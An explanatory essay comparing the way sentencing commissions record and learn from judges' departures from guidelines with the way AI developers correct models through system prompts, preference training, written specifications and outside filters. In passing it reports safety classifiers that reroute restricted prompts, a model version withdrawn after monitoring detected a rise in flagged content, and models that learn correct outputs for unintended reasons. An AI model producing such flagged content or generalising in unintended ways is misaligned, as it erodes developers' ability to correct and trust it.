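# What records of sentencing departures teach about correcting AI systems

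## Sentencing guidelines, departures and the records judges leave

A sentencing commission is a public body that writes guidelines for judges' sentences, collects records of the sentences they then impose, and revises the guidelines partly on that evidence. The United States has one for its federal courts, and several states, including Virginia and Maryland, have their own. The federal commission sits in the judicial branch and has up to seven voting members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than four may belong to the same political party, and at least three must be federal judges, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's staff primer, *Federal Sentencing* (2025).

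The guidelines recommend a sentencing range for each case. When a judge departs from the guidelines by sentencing outside that range, the commission asks for the reason. Federal judges alone now depart more than 30,000 times a year. These records form a very large archive of real cases in which decision-makers disagreed with the written rules they started from, and the rules' recommendation is known for each one.

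### How an offence becomes a range

Under the federal guidelines, the judge uses addition to work out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI, then looks up the two on a grid. The grid has 258 boxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), and each box gives a sentencing range in months for a typical case.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission illustrates this with an invented bank robber who brandished a toy gun, took $25,000 and had a minor drive the getaway car. Robbery starts at level 20. The judge adds two levels because the money came from a financial institution, three for a "dangerous weapon" (a toy that closely resembles a real gun counts as one), and one because the loss exceeded $20,000, even though the bank got its money back. The judge adds two more because the robber recruited and directed the driver,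 and another two because the driver was a minor, for a total of 30. The judge then subtracts three for a timely guilty plea and a full admission.

That leaves an offense level of 27. For criminal history, an old assault conviction falls outside the time limits and adds no points. A more recent drug conviction adds one point, plus two because the robber was still on probation for it. Three points put him in category II, and level 27 in category II means 78 to 97 months in prison. The robbery statute alone would allow anything from no prison to 20 years.

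A single finding can change the sentencing range substantially. Without the toy gun, the level drops to 24, for which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives 57 to 71 months in the same category. The toy therefore adds 21 months to the bottom of the range, although the indictment in the example does not mention a weapon. The judge only has to find it more likely than not that the robber brandished one.

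### From binding rules to advice

Before the guidelines took effect in November 1987, federal judges chose sentences from wide statutory ranges, and a parole commission later decided when to release the prisoner. Similar offenders served very different terms. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished parole, created the Commission and required it to write detailed guidelines with narrow ranges. The top of a range may exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

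The guidelines originally bound judges. A judge could depart from them only on a ground that the manual supplied, or because of a circumstance "not adequately taken into consideration" by the Commission when it wrote the guideline. A judge who departed for the second reason was therefore claiming that the guidance had a gap.

Two federal statutes create a record of judges' reasons for their sentences. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3553(c), the judge must state the reasons for a sentence in open court, and must give a specific reason for a sentence outside the guideline range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission has described this requirement as one of the Sentencing Reform Act's innovations, along with appellate review of sentences, which had barely existed before. Under 28 U.S.C. § 994(w), the court must send the Commission documents from the case within 30 days of judgment. These include the judgment, the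 charging document, any plea agreement, the presentence report and the statement of reasons. In the presentence report, a probation officer describes the offence and the offender and proposes a guideline calculation. The statement of reasons is the form on which the judge records the calculation and the grounds for the sentence. Most districts seal this form, so the Commission can study explanations that the public does not see.

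Kitchens (2025), in *Commission Collection of Individual Sentencing Data*, reports that courts sent the Commission 302,292 documents on 64,124 defendants in fiscal 2023. Software extracts some fields, and staff enter the rest by hand into a file that goes back to 1991. Staff then recheck every case with a sentence outside the guideline range to verify the sentence, the range and the court's reasons.

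Before 2005, a judge could make findings like the one about the toy gun under a lower standard of proof than a jury would apply, and those findings could raise a range that the judge then had to follow. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. The Court struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, which left them "effectively advisory". Judges still find facts in the same way and calculate the range, but it no longer binds them.

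The guidelines are advisory, but they still carry weight. The judge must start from the guideline range, and an appeal court will ordinarily reverse a sentence based on a miscalculated range. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, but they may not presume that a sentence outside it is unreasonable. The permitted presumption still gives judges who want to avoid reversal a reason to stay within the range.

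### Departure and variance

After *Booker*, federal judges could sentence outside the guideline range in two ways. A departure, in the narrow federal sense, was based on a ground in the guidelines manual. A variance is based on the general sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a), which lists seven factors a judge must consider. These include the nature of the offence, the defendant's history, and the need to avoid unwarranted disparity, meaning different treatment of people whose cases do not differ in any relevant way.

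If the bank robber had helped prosecutors convict someone else and they asked for a lower sentence in return, the reduction would be a departure, because the manual provides for it. It would be a variance if the judge instead read about his childhood and recent work record and decided that 60 months was enough.

The Commission learns from the first sentence that a provision it wrote is in use. It learns from the second that a judge calculated the guideline range and thought it wrong for this defendant, which could mean that the guideline is flawed, that the facts were unusual, or that this judge is lenient.

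Whether a sentence is classed as a departure or a variance depends partly on accidents of procedure. In *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) the Supreme Court held that judges need not give the parties advance notice of a variance, as they had to with a departure, and the shift towards variances grew afterwards. Variance is also partly a leftover category. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* for fiscal 2025 defines it as a sentence outside the range for which the court cited no guideline reason, and includes cases in which the court gave no reason at all. In November 2025 the Commission removed nearly all departure grounds from the manual, and most sentences outside the range are now variances. In the wider sense, which also fits the states, a departure is any decision outside what the guidance recommends.

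### Voluntary guidelines in Virginia and Maryland

Virginia ended discretionary parole in January 1995 and set up a commission to advise judges under the new rules. The commission's guidelines cover about 95% of felony sentencings, and judges have always been free to reject them. Judges who reject them must give a written reason on the guidelines worksheet. The commission offers a standard list of reasons, but judges may write their own and may give more than one. Maryland's guidelines are also voluntary, and its commission asks judges for a reason when they depart from them.

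The Virginia recommendations also have a different origin from the federal ones. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) explains that recommendations for nonviolent offenders with no violent record are based on the time such offenders actually served in the years before the state abolished parole. For violent offenders, the recommendation can be as much as six times the historical figure. Congress, by contrast, told the federal Commission to raise existing penalties for many types of crime. Judges will presumably agree more readily with a guideline based on past practice than with one designed to change it.

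The width of the ranges also affects how much disagreement departures reveal. Virginia's ranges are broad by design, so that judges can exercise discretion without leaving them. In fiscal 2025, among offenders whose recommendation exceeded six months and whose sentence fell within the range, 76% received less than the midpoint. That pattern has held since 1995. Judges seem to consistently think the recommendations are slightly high, but they didn't have to explain these sentences because none was a departure. With narrow ranges, like the federal ones, more of this disagreement appears as departures.

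### The loop

These systems, whether federal or state, binding or voluntary, follow the same cycle. A commission issues guidance, and judges start from it when deciding cases. A judge who departs from the guidance records the departure and the reason for it. The commission analyses the accumulated records and revises the guidance, which judges then use in new cases. The Supreme Court has described the judge and the federal Commission as pursuing the same objectives, "the one, at retail, the other at wholesale".

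Amending the federal sentencing guidelines is slow. Each year's cycle starts in late spring, when the U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes a list of priorities and invites comment. According to a Commission notice, three members must vote to publish a proposed amendment, and four must vote to adopt it. More public comment and a hearing take place between those votes. The Commission sends adopted amendments to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect on 1 November unless Congress passes a law to modify or block them. A problem listed as a priority in June can therefore lead to a change in the guidelines in November of the following year, about 17 months later.

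Courts must use the guidelines manual in effect on the day of sentencing, unless it has become harsher since the offence. If an amendment lowers a sentencing range, the Sentencing Commission decides whether people already in prison may apply for a shorter sentence. The Commission has adopted more than 800 amendments since 1987.

Judges' reasons are considered here alongside input from members of the public, expert witnesses and Congress. Virginia links judges' reasons to guideline revisions more explicitly. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission calls departure reasons "an important part of the analysis" when it considers revisions each year.

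### How often judges depart

In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), federal judges sentenced within the guideline range in 51.5% of cases. Another 31.2% were variances, and the rest were departures in the narrow sense. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* breaks the total down further.

| Federal sentences, fiscal 2025 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
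| Within the guideline range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Departure for substantial assistance to prosecutors | 5,423 | 8.2% |
| Departure under an early disposition ("fast-track") programme | 4,012 | 6.1% |
| Other departures, up or down | 2,045 | 3.1% |
| Variance below the range, with government support | 6,338 | 9.6% |
| Variance below the range, without government support | 11,349 | 17.2% |
| Variance above the range | 2,890 | 4.4% |

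In just over half of the sentences outside the range, prosecutors had asked for the lower sentence or agreed to it, so the share outside the range overstates how often judges reject the guidelines. Judges went below the range without such support in about 19% of all sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission also reports that 68.8% of sentences were "under the Guidelines Manual", which makes adherence look higher because it counts narrow-sense departures as following the manual. Both measures are reasonable, but anyone comparing two systems needs to know which one is being used.

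The mix of cases affects the rate just as much. Judges stayed within the range in 69.8% of immigration cases and 29.0% of drug trafficking cases, and immigration made up well over a third of the caseload. Without immigration cases, the national rate falls to about 40%. The rate also varied by district. It was 76.4% in the Western District of Texas and 11.8% in the Northern District of California. The national rate was 51.4% in 2019, fell to 41.9% by 2022 and had recovered by 2025, while the guidelines remained advisory throughout.

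The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026) gives a preliminary within-range share of 59.1% for October 2025 to March 2026. Fast-track cases account for five percentage points of that share. The Commission used to class these cases as departures but now includes the fast-track reduction in the range calculation, so much of the apparent rise in agreement with the guidelines comes from this reclassification.

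Virginia's sentencing commission counted 81.4% of judges' decisions in the state's 2025 fiscal year as agreeing with its guidelines, a share known as the concurrence rate. Judges went below the recommended sentence in 9.6% of cases and above it in 9%. The commission takes this near-even split as a sign that its recommendations still suit typical cases. The concurrence rate was 89.7% in the Radford area and 63.3% in Arlington.

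Virginia's 81.4% concurrence rate also depends partly on how the state defines concurrence. Virginia counts a sentence within 5% of the range as concurring, along with certain sentences to time already served. Since July 2021 it has also lowered the bottom of the range, often to zero, when the judge finds that the defendant gave substantial assistance, accepted responsibility or expressed remorse. Judges made that finding in 17.8% of cases, and just over half of the sentences in those cases would otherwise have counted as departures. Those sentences account for roughly nine percentage points of the concurrence rate.

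The recorded reasons are also incomplete. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission could not identify a judge's reason in 337 of 1,677 sentences below the guidelines and 284 of 1,924 above, about one in six overall. (The same report gives different totals elsewhere, 1,714 and 1,612.) The most common reason judges gave in both directions was that they had accepted a plea agreement, which does not explain why the parties agreed on that sentence.

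A correction channel is the whole process by which a person's objection to an AI system's behaviour leads to a lasting change in that behaviour. Whoever runs one has to work out, as a sentencing commission does, which objections show that the guidance is wrong. Sentencing commissions have been doing this since before any of today's AI systems existed, with named judges, written reasons and published revisions. Their files show what such reasons can reveal and how often they explain nothing.

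## How a correction reaches an AI system, and where the comparison holds

A judge who departs from the sentencing guidelines gives the reasons on a standard form, which goes to the body that can change the guidelines. Objections to an AI model's behaviour have no standard form and don't all go to the same place. A user may press a thumbs-down button, a contractor may mark one answer as worse than another, or a publisher may sue. The developer can respond by changing the instructions the model reads, the human judgments it learns from, the written specification of how it should behave, or the filters around it.

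| Route | What the record holds | Who decides | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time instructions | New wording and its date | The developer's staff | As soon as the text changes | Conversations that include the instructions |
| Preference training | Which of two answers a person chose | Annotators, pair by pair, under the developer's instructions | A training run and a release | Every product that uses the new model |
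| Written specification | The amended text | The developer's staff and approvers | Up to months between text and behaviour | Every model trained on the text |
| Outside filters | Which exchanges set off the filter | The developer | No retraining of the main model | Traffic that passes through the filter |

### Editing the instructions a model reads

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's apps put one at the start of every conversation with its Claude models, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, and the company publishes the core text. The developer can edit the prompt without training the model again. In November 2025, Anthropic added a line to the prompts of two models already in use, telling them they don't have to apologise to people who are needlessly rude (Willison, 2025).

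In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. People had often complained about Claude's style, and the new prompt tells it to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Another new passage forbids reproducing song lyrics. It appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. He has to guess, because Anthropic publishes the rules without the objections that led to them. It also leaves out some rules, including a procedure for ending abusive conversations that Fable 5.1 described to Willison.

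Edits to the system prompt don't apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Those companies get the model without the line about "genuinely", so it presumably still has the habit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log of changes, shows the same difference in reach. In January 2026 the company used a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in ChatGPT. Nineteen days later it updated the model in both ChatGPT and the API to give it a more measured tone.

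### Preference training

Developers commonly use preference training to change the learned behaviour itself. An annotator, often a contractor, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses tens of thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual mathematics. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

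P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If the reward model scores the rejected answer two points higher, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 12%, and training sharply raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's.

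The formula does not include the annotators' reasons. Suppose 100 annotators compare a blunt answer with a gentle one, and 73 pick the gentle one. The best fit gives the gentle answer a lead of about one point. That lead would be the same whether all 100 slightly preferred the gentle answer but wavered, or 73 strongly preferred it and 27 strongly preferred the blunt one. A sentencing commission would be in a similar position if it received the sentences without the statements of reasons.

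In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point:

maximise: average r(x, y) − λ × KL(new model, starting model),

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An annotator's objection therefore passes through two rounds of learning before it affects what a user sees, and each round can lose some of it. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice on about 75% of unseen pairs in one dataset and 78% in another.

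A single objection also has little weight, because the Anthropic dataset has 43,835 training pairs. But whatever the reward model learns from those pairs applies to any answer to any prompt, including prompts on subjects no annotator considered.

The developer's influence comes mostly from choosing the annotators and writing their instructions. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic's researchers largely let crowdworkers use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI selected annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

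Retraining can be fairly quick. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and by 16 March had shipped an update to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The company doesn't disclose how it made that change, so thirteen days is only a rough guide to how long retraining takes.

### Training on a written specification

A developer can also amend its specification and train its models to follow the new text. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's specification, the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its current models do.

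Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a similar document. It covers the company's mainline models but not some specialised ones. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote it and list "several Claude models" among the authors. Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Bloomberg, 2026).

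The ranking step grew out of a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI model compares pairs of answers against written principles in place of a human annotator. The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that this speeds up corrections. When the principles change, the developer can have the AI rank answers again under the new wording, whereas human annotators would have to learn the new policy and label a fresh set of answers.

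Researchers are also testing whether a rule can be introduced earlier in training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) started from a short description of a fact, rule or motivation and generated varied documents about it. It then trained three base models on these documents, in amounts ranging from one million to one billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), before teaching the models to follow instructions. Even with this method, the model learns from a large amount of text about the rule and never looks the rule up.

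Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses. In one, the developer instructs the model to always reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The model complies by writing one, because the developer's instruction outranks the user's. An automated grader scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

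These percentages are rough. The prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise, and the older models were trained before some of the clauses existed. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also got the top score. Guo and Wolfe also found that the grader was more accurate when they gave it a short note on what compliance meant in each case, which suggests that the written text alone could be read in different ways.

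### Filters outside the model

Developers also place separate software around a model to block, flag or redirect exchanges. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent restricted ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At least 95% of early sessions never triggered this switch. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again with version 5.1 in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented that release as a response to customers' concerns.

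A filter doesn't change how the model itself behaves, so a developer may use one while preparing a more lasting correction. In 2025 OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, from its faster models to slower reasoning models. That October it retrained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations, reported that the model now did so as well as the reasoning model, and began routing them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

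A filter leaves a log of what triggered it. Someone reading the log can discover a problem that nobody has objected to, but the log doesn't contain anyone's reasons.

### Who is the judge?

Sentencing can be mapped onto AI in two ways, and they give different answers about what to record and what to fix.

One way to compare the two is to treat the AI's output as the recommendation and the person who decides whether to follow it as the judge. When a doctor dismisses a software warning about a prescription, or a programmer rejects suggested code, that override is the departure. As in sentencing, the recommendation, the final decision and the facts of the case can all be recorded, so this comparison suits organisations that use AI to advise their staff.

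The comparison is weaker when someone has to trace the error. The federal calculation shows how much the bank robber's toy gun added to the range, so a judge who objects can point to the provision responsible. A language model's recommendation comes with no such calculation, so an override shows that a person rejected the result but not which part of the model or its training produced it.

In the other mapping, the specification is the guidance, and annotators or models depart from it. An annotator departs by choosing the answer that ranks lower under the specification, and a model by giving a response that violates a clause. The compliance rates that Guo and Wolfe report are then a kind of concurrence rate.

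Annotators and models depart from rules for different reasons, though. An annotator, like a judge, may think a rule is wrong for the case. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully match the Model Spec: training lags behind the text, training accidentally teaches something else, no training can cover every situation, and a model can learn the right outputs for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. None of these involves disagreement with the rule. A model's departure is therefore mainly evidence about training, and a developer who rewrote the specification to match it would be treating a training failure as a reason to change the rule. The exception is a clause with several reasonable readings, which OpenAI revises when it finds that the ambiguity leads to different behaviour.

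### Caputo's comparison with jurisprudence

Caputo argues that models act like judges as well as help them, because they interpret language and choose between possible courses of action. In his comparison, training data corresponds to precedent, a prompt to a new case, and the output to a kind of holding, the court's decision on the point at issue. Judges and models both extend past patterns to new facts, and when those patterns support several answers, something else has to settle the choice.

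Caputo draws on two legal theorists to suggest what that might be. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should first find the interpretations that fit past decisions and then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares the first step to a model's initial training on a large body of text, and the second to later training on principles, as in Constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein put more weight on analogies between particular cases, because people can often agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it.

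A team at the University of Washington has tried to apply the second idea to AI. The researchers took legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which features would change their view of a good answer, such as the user's location or whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then generated versions of each case that varied these features, and members of the public judged the AI's possible responses. When Caputo wrote, nobody had trained a model on the results.

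Caputo worries mainly that principles are vague. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on little more than the idea that it should do what is good for humanity. The model did well at recognising harmful answers, but the researchers acknowledged that it had to take the meaning of that phrase from its training data. Caputo proposes adding rules for ranking principles when they conflict, and a stock of decided cases to show what each principle means in practice. The people who judge those cases could also explain their decisions in writing, which would add reasons to a process that now mostly collects choices.

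The comparison with judges is persuasive as an account of how a model reaches an answer, but less useful for working out how to correct the model. Caputo has in mind courts whose decisions bind later courts, so that the law improves case by case. In sentencing, however, one judge's sentence does not bind other judges, and the commission has to collect thousands of sentences before it can decide what to change. A developer with many objections to review is more like the commission than the judge.

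### How annotators and models use their discretion

Buyl and colleagues tested the comparison with data. They set out to measure "alignment discretion", the latitude annotators have in deciding which answer is better, in two public collections of human preferences. They used 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 16,422 evaluation pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which came from a group at Peking University. In some of the PKU data, annotators also recorded separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer.

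Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers supplied 21 from an earlier public consultation run by Anthropic. These include "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For every pair, they asked GPT-4o which answer followed each principle better, and allowed it to pick neither. They presented the answers in both orders and threw out verdicts that changed with the order.

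Each pair then fell into one of three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different answers. In the remaining pairs, no principle favours either answer. Conflicts made up only 15–20% of pairs.

The researchers then calculated several measures:

- Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the answer that the principles opposed, leaving out pairs where the annotator had no preference.
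- Supremacy is how often an annotator sides with one principle over another when the two conflict.
- Priority turns those results into a single ranking of principles, in the way that chess ratings turn results into a ranking of players. The calculation uses the same σ function as the reward model.
- Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 0%, complete reversal gives 100%, and unrelated rankings would average 50%.

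In Anthropic's data, human annotators went against the principles in 28.9% of the pairs on which the principles agreed. In the PKU data, they did so in 14.4% of such pairs when judging overall preference, 20.0% when judging helpfulness and 14.0% when judging safety.

| | Against agreeing principles: Anthropic data | Against agreeing principles: PKU data | Discrepancy with humans: Anthropic data | Discrepancy with humans: PKU data |
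|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before preference training | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after preference training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before preference training | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
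| Mistral-7B after preference training | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's very low rates in the first two columns mean little, because GPT-4o also decided what the principles favoured.

The human figures are harder to interpret than the word "arbitrariness" suggests. The annotators had never seen the 21 principles, so judging their choices by them is like writing sentencing guidelines today and counting every earlier sentence outside them as a departure. Someone who chose against the consensus may have been careless, or may have cared about something missing from the list, such as factual accuracy or a clear style. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favoured. Without a recorded reason, no one can tell which of these happened, so 28.9%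 is better read as the share of consensus choices that the principles can't explain.

When principles did conflict, the people who labelled Anthropic's data most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they favoured no principle every time. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were among the principles they favoured least often, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

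The reward models learned these priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama's discrepancy with humans was 69% before preference training and 71% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. Its ranking of principles was further from the human one than an unrelated ranking would be on average. If this result is general, a developer could collect good objections, build a reward model that reflects them, and still end up with a language model that doesn't.

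The result may not generalize. Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B are small models, and the researchers trained compressed versions of them. The commercial models in the table are now old. The researchers also measured a language model's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, whereas preference training changes the answers it writes. A model could learn to write more like the annotators wanted and still make poor choices when asked to compare. Still, the study shows that a developer can't assume the final model has the same priorities as a well-trained reward model.

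Buyl and colleagues liken current practice to a kangaroo court and call for datasets that record annotators' discretionary decisions and the reasons for them. Federal law already requires something close to this of judges.

### Where the analogy fails

Either side can appeal a federal sentence, and a higher court can send it back. An annotator's choice has no named parties, and nobody outside the company is likely to see it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that model training lacks most of the law's devices for consistent interpretation. In law, for example, agencies turn broad statutes into detailed rules, and courts can consult legislative records when a statute's wording is unclear.

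The two systems also spread mistakes differently. A lenient or harsh judge affects the cases in one courtroom. An amended guideline applies across the country at once, but hundreds of judges then decide separately whether to follow it, and a commission learns partly from the differences between them. A model update can reach every user within days, with no independent decision-makers in between, so any error in it recurs wherever the same situation arises. A developer can compensate by running two versions side by side on similar requests, which a commission could hardly do with prison terms.

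The biggest difference is in how a new rule takes effect. When the Sentencing Commission lowers an offence level by two, a judge reads the amended manual and subtracts two. The judge may still depart, but knows what changed. A developer that retrains a model alters millions of numerical settings, hoping to produce the intended behaviour, and other behaviour may change too. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week. The version was meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but OpenAI's monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

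Run-time instructions come closest to an amended manual, since the model receives the new wording whenever it answers. A developer can also withdraw a bad instruction by deleting it. But an instruction works only where the developer includes it, and even then the model may not follow it.

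## Designing the record of a departure

However an AI model is corrected, someone first has to write down what went wrong so that other people can count the errors and act on them. Federal judges have recorded departures on a standard form for more than twenty years. The courts issued a new version in November 2025, the month the Sentencing Commission removed most departure grounds from its manual.

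### The federal form

U.S. Courts' *Statement of Reasons* (2025) is four pages long and begins with the facts. The judge either adopts the presentence report unchanged or lists corrections to it, grouped by the chapter of the guidelines manual they affect. Suppose the judge in the bank robbery example found that the robber had no toy gun. The judge would record that correction here, and the range would fall from 78–97 months to 57–71. A sentence of 60 months would then be within the range, and the judge would have no departure to explain.

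Another judge might accept that the robber brandished the toy and still choose 60 months. The sentence is the same, but the first judge disagreed with the probation officer about what happened, and the second disagreed with the recommendation. The two departures would look identical in a log that held only the original recommendation and the final decision.

The next boxes cover mandatory minimum sentences and plea agreements. The judge then enters the final offence level, criminal history category and range, and ticks a box to show whether the sentence falls within, below or above that range. If the range spans more than 24 months, the judge must give reasons even for a sentence within it.

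For a sentence below the range, the judge also records whether prosecutors opposed it, did not oppose it, or asked for it. If they asked for it, the judge marks whether the sentence went below what they recommended. These answers help show how far a low sentence was the judge's own idea. The form has no box for the defence's position, so a reader can't tell whether the judge accepted a defence argument or thought of the reason independently.

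The page of reasons has about 50 boxes, and the judge may tick any number of them. Some concern the offence, such as its impact on the victim. Many concern the defendant, such as military service or a troubled childhood. Others repeat the purposes of sentencing in § 3553(a), the general sentencing statute. A few boxes have a blank line for details, and the last page has space for anything else. A box near the end of the list is marked "Policy Disagreement with the Guidelines" and has a line for specifying the disagreement.

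### An unusual case or a bad rule

Two judges might each give the bank robber 60 months when the toy gun is proved and the range is 78 to 97 months. One does so because the robber had a terrible childhood and has since held a steady job. The other does so because he thinks three extra levels are too many for any toy gun.

The first judge does not object to the toy gun provision. If the Commission responded by weakening it, robbers who used toy guns but had comfortable childhoods would also get shorter sentences, which this judge never proposed. The second judge would give a lower sentence to every robber who used a toy gun. If many judges agree, the Commission has a reason to review the provision. A single code such as "range too high" would cover both objections, and the Commission could not tell them apart later without reading the files.

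The federal form mostly separates reasons specific to the case from disagreements with the guideline, but some boxes are ambiguous. One covers cases where the offence level "overstates or understates the seriousness of the offense". A judge could tick it because this particular robbery was mild, or because the guideline treats all such robberies too harshly. The "specify" line may make the reason clear, if the judge fills it in. Another box refers to the career offender guideline, which sharply raises the range for some repeat offenders. It is listed with the defendant's personal characteristics, near "Military Service", and has no line for details, although a judge who ticks it may well object to the guideline itself.

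It would help to add a question to the form about whether the judge would give the same reduction to an ordinary defendant under this provision. A judge who answers yes should also name the provision. The form already has 50 boxes for reasons, so this would be a small addition, and it would give a commission the evidence it most needs.

### When judges tick everything

In fiscal 2025, judges gave 99,724 reasons for 17,687 variances below the range, an average of 5.6 per sentence, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reasons Given by Sentencing Courts for Downward Variances from the Guideline Range*. The Commission reports each reason as a share of all reasons, which makes the common ones look rarer than they are. The last column below instead divides each reason's count by the number of sentences.

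| Reason for a downward variance, fiscal 2025 | Times cited | Share of all reasons | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and characteristics of the defendant | 11,973 | 12.0% | 68% |
| Seriousness of the offence, respect for law, just punishment | 8,176 | 8.2% | 46% |
| Adequate deterrence | 7,088 | 7.1% | 40% |
| Nature and circumstances of the offence | 6,539 | 6.6% | 37% |
| Protecting the public from further crimes | 4,995 | 5.0% | 28% |
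| Avoiding unwarranted disparity | 4,436 | 4.4% | 25% |
| Family ties and responsibilities | 4,414 | 4.4% | 25% |
| Criminal history issues | 4,035 | 4.0% | 23% |
| Aberrant behaviour | 695 | 0.7% | 4% |

The six most common reasons all restate factors in the general sentencing statute. Judges have to consider those factors in every case, so citing them explains very little about why a particular sentence was low. Four less common reasons (correctional treatment, training, medical care and restitution) also come from the statute. Together, the ten make up 48% of all the reasons cited.

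Some of these reasons could support a sentence either above or below the range, and the form has a single list for both. A judge who ticks "adequate deterrence" for a 60-month sentence presumably means that 60 months will deter enough. Another judge could tick the same box for a 120-month sentence, meaning that 97 months would not.

Judges cited acceptance of responsibility 3,142 times as a reason for departing, although the guidelines already reduce the offence level for it. They may think the standard reduction is too small, which would be useful to know, or they may just be listing everything in the defendant's favour.

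The form has no place to mark the main reason. If one reason out of 5.6 settled the sentence, someone picking a reason at random from the file would find it less than one time in five.

Judges gave fewer reasons per case for departures in the narrow sense. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reasons Given by Sentencing Courts for Downward Departures from the Guideline Range* lists 38,037 reasons for 11,231 sentences in the same year, or 3.4 each. Judges cited substantial assistance or a fast-track programme 9,482 times in those cases. Each is a specific event that someone can check, and a judge who cites one has less need to give other reasons.

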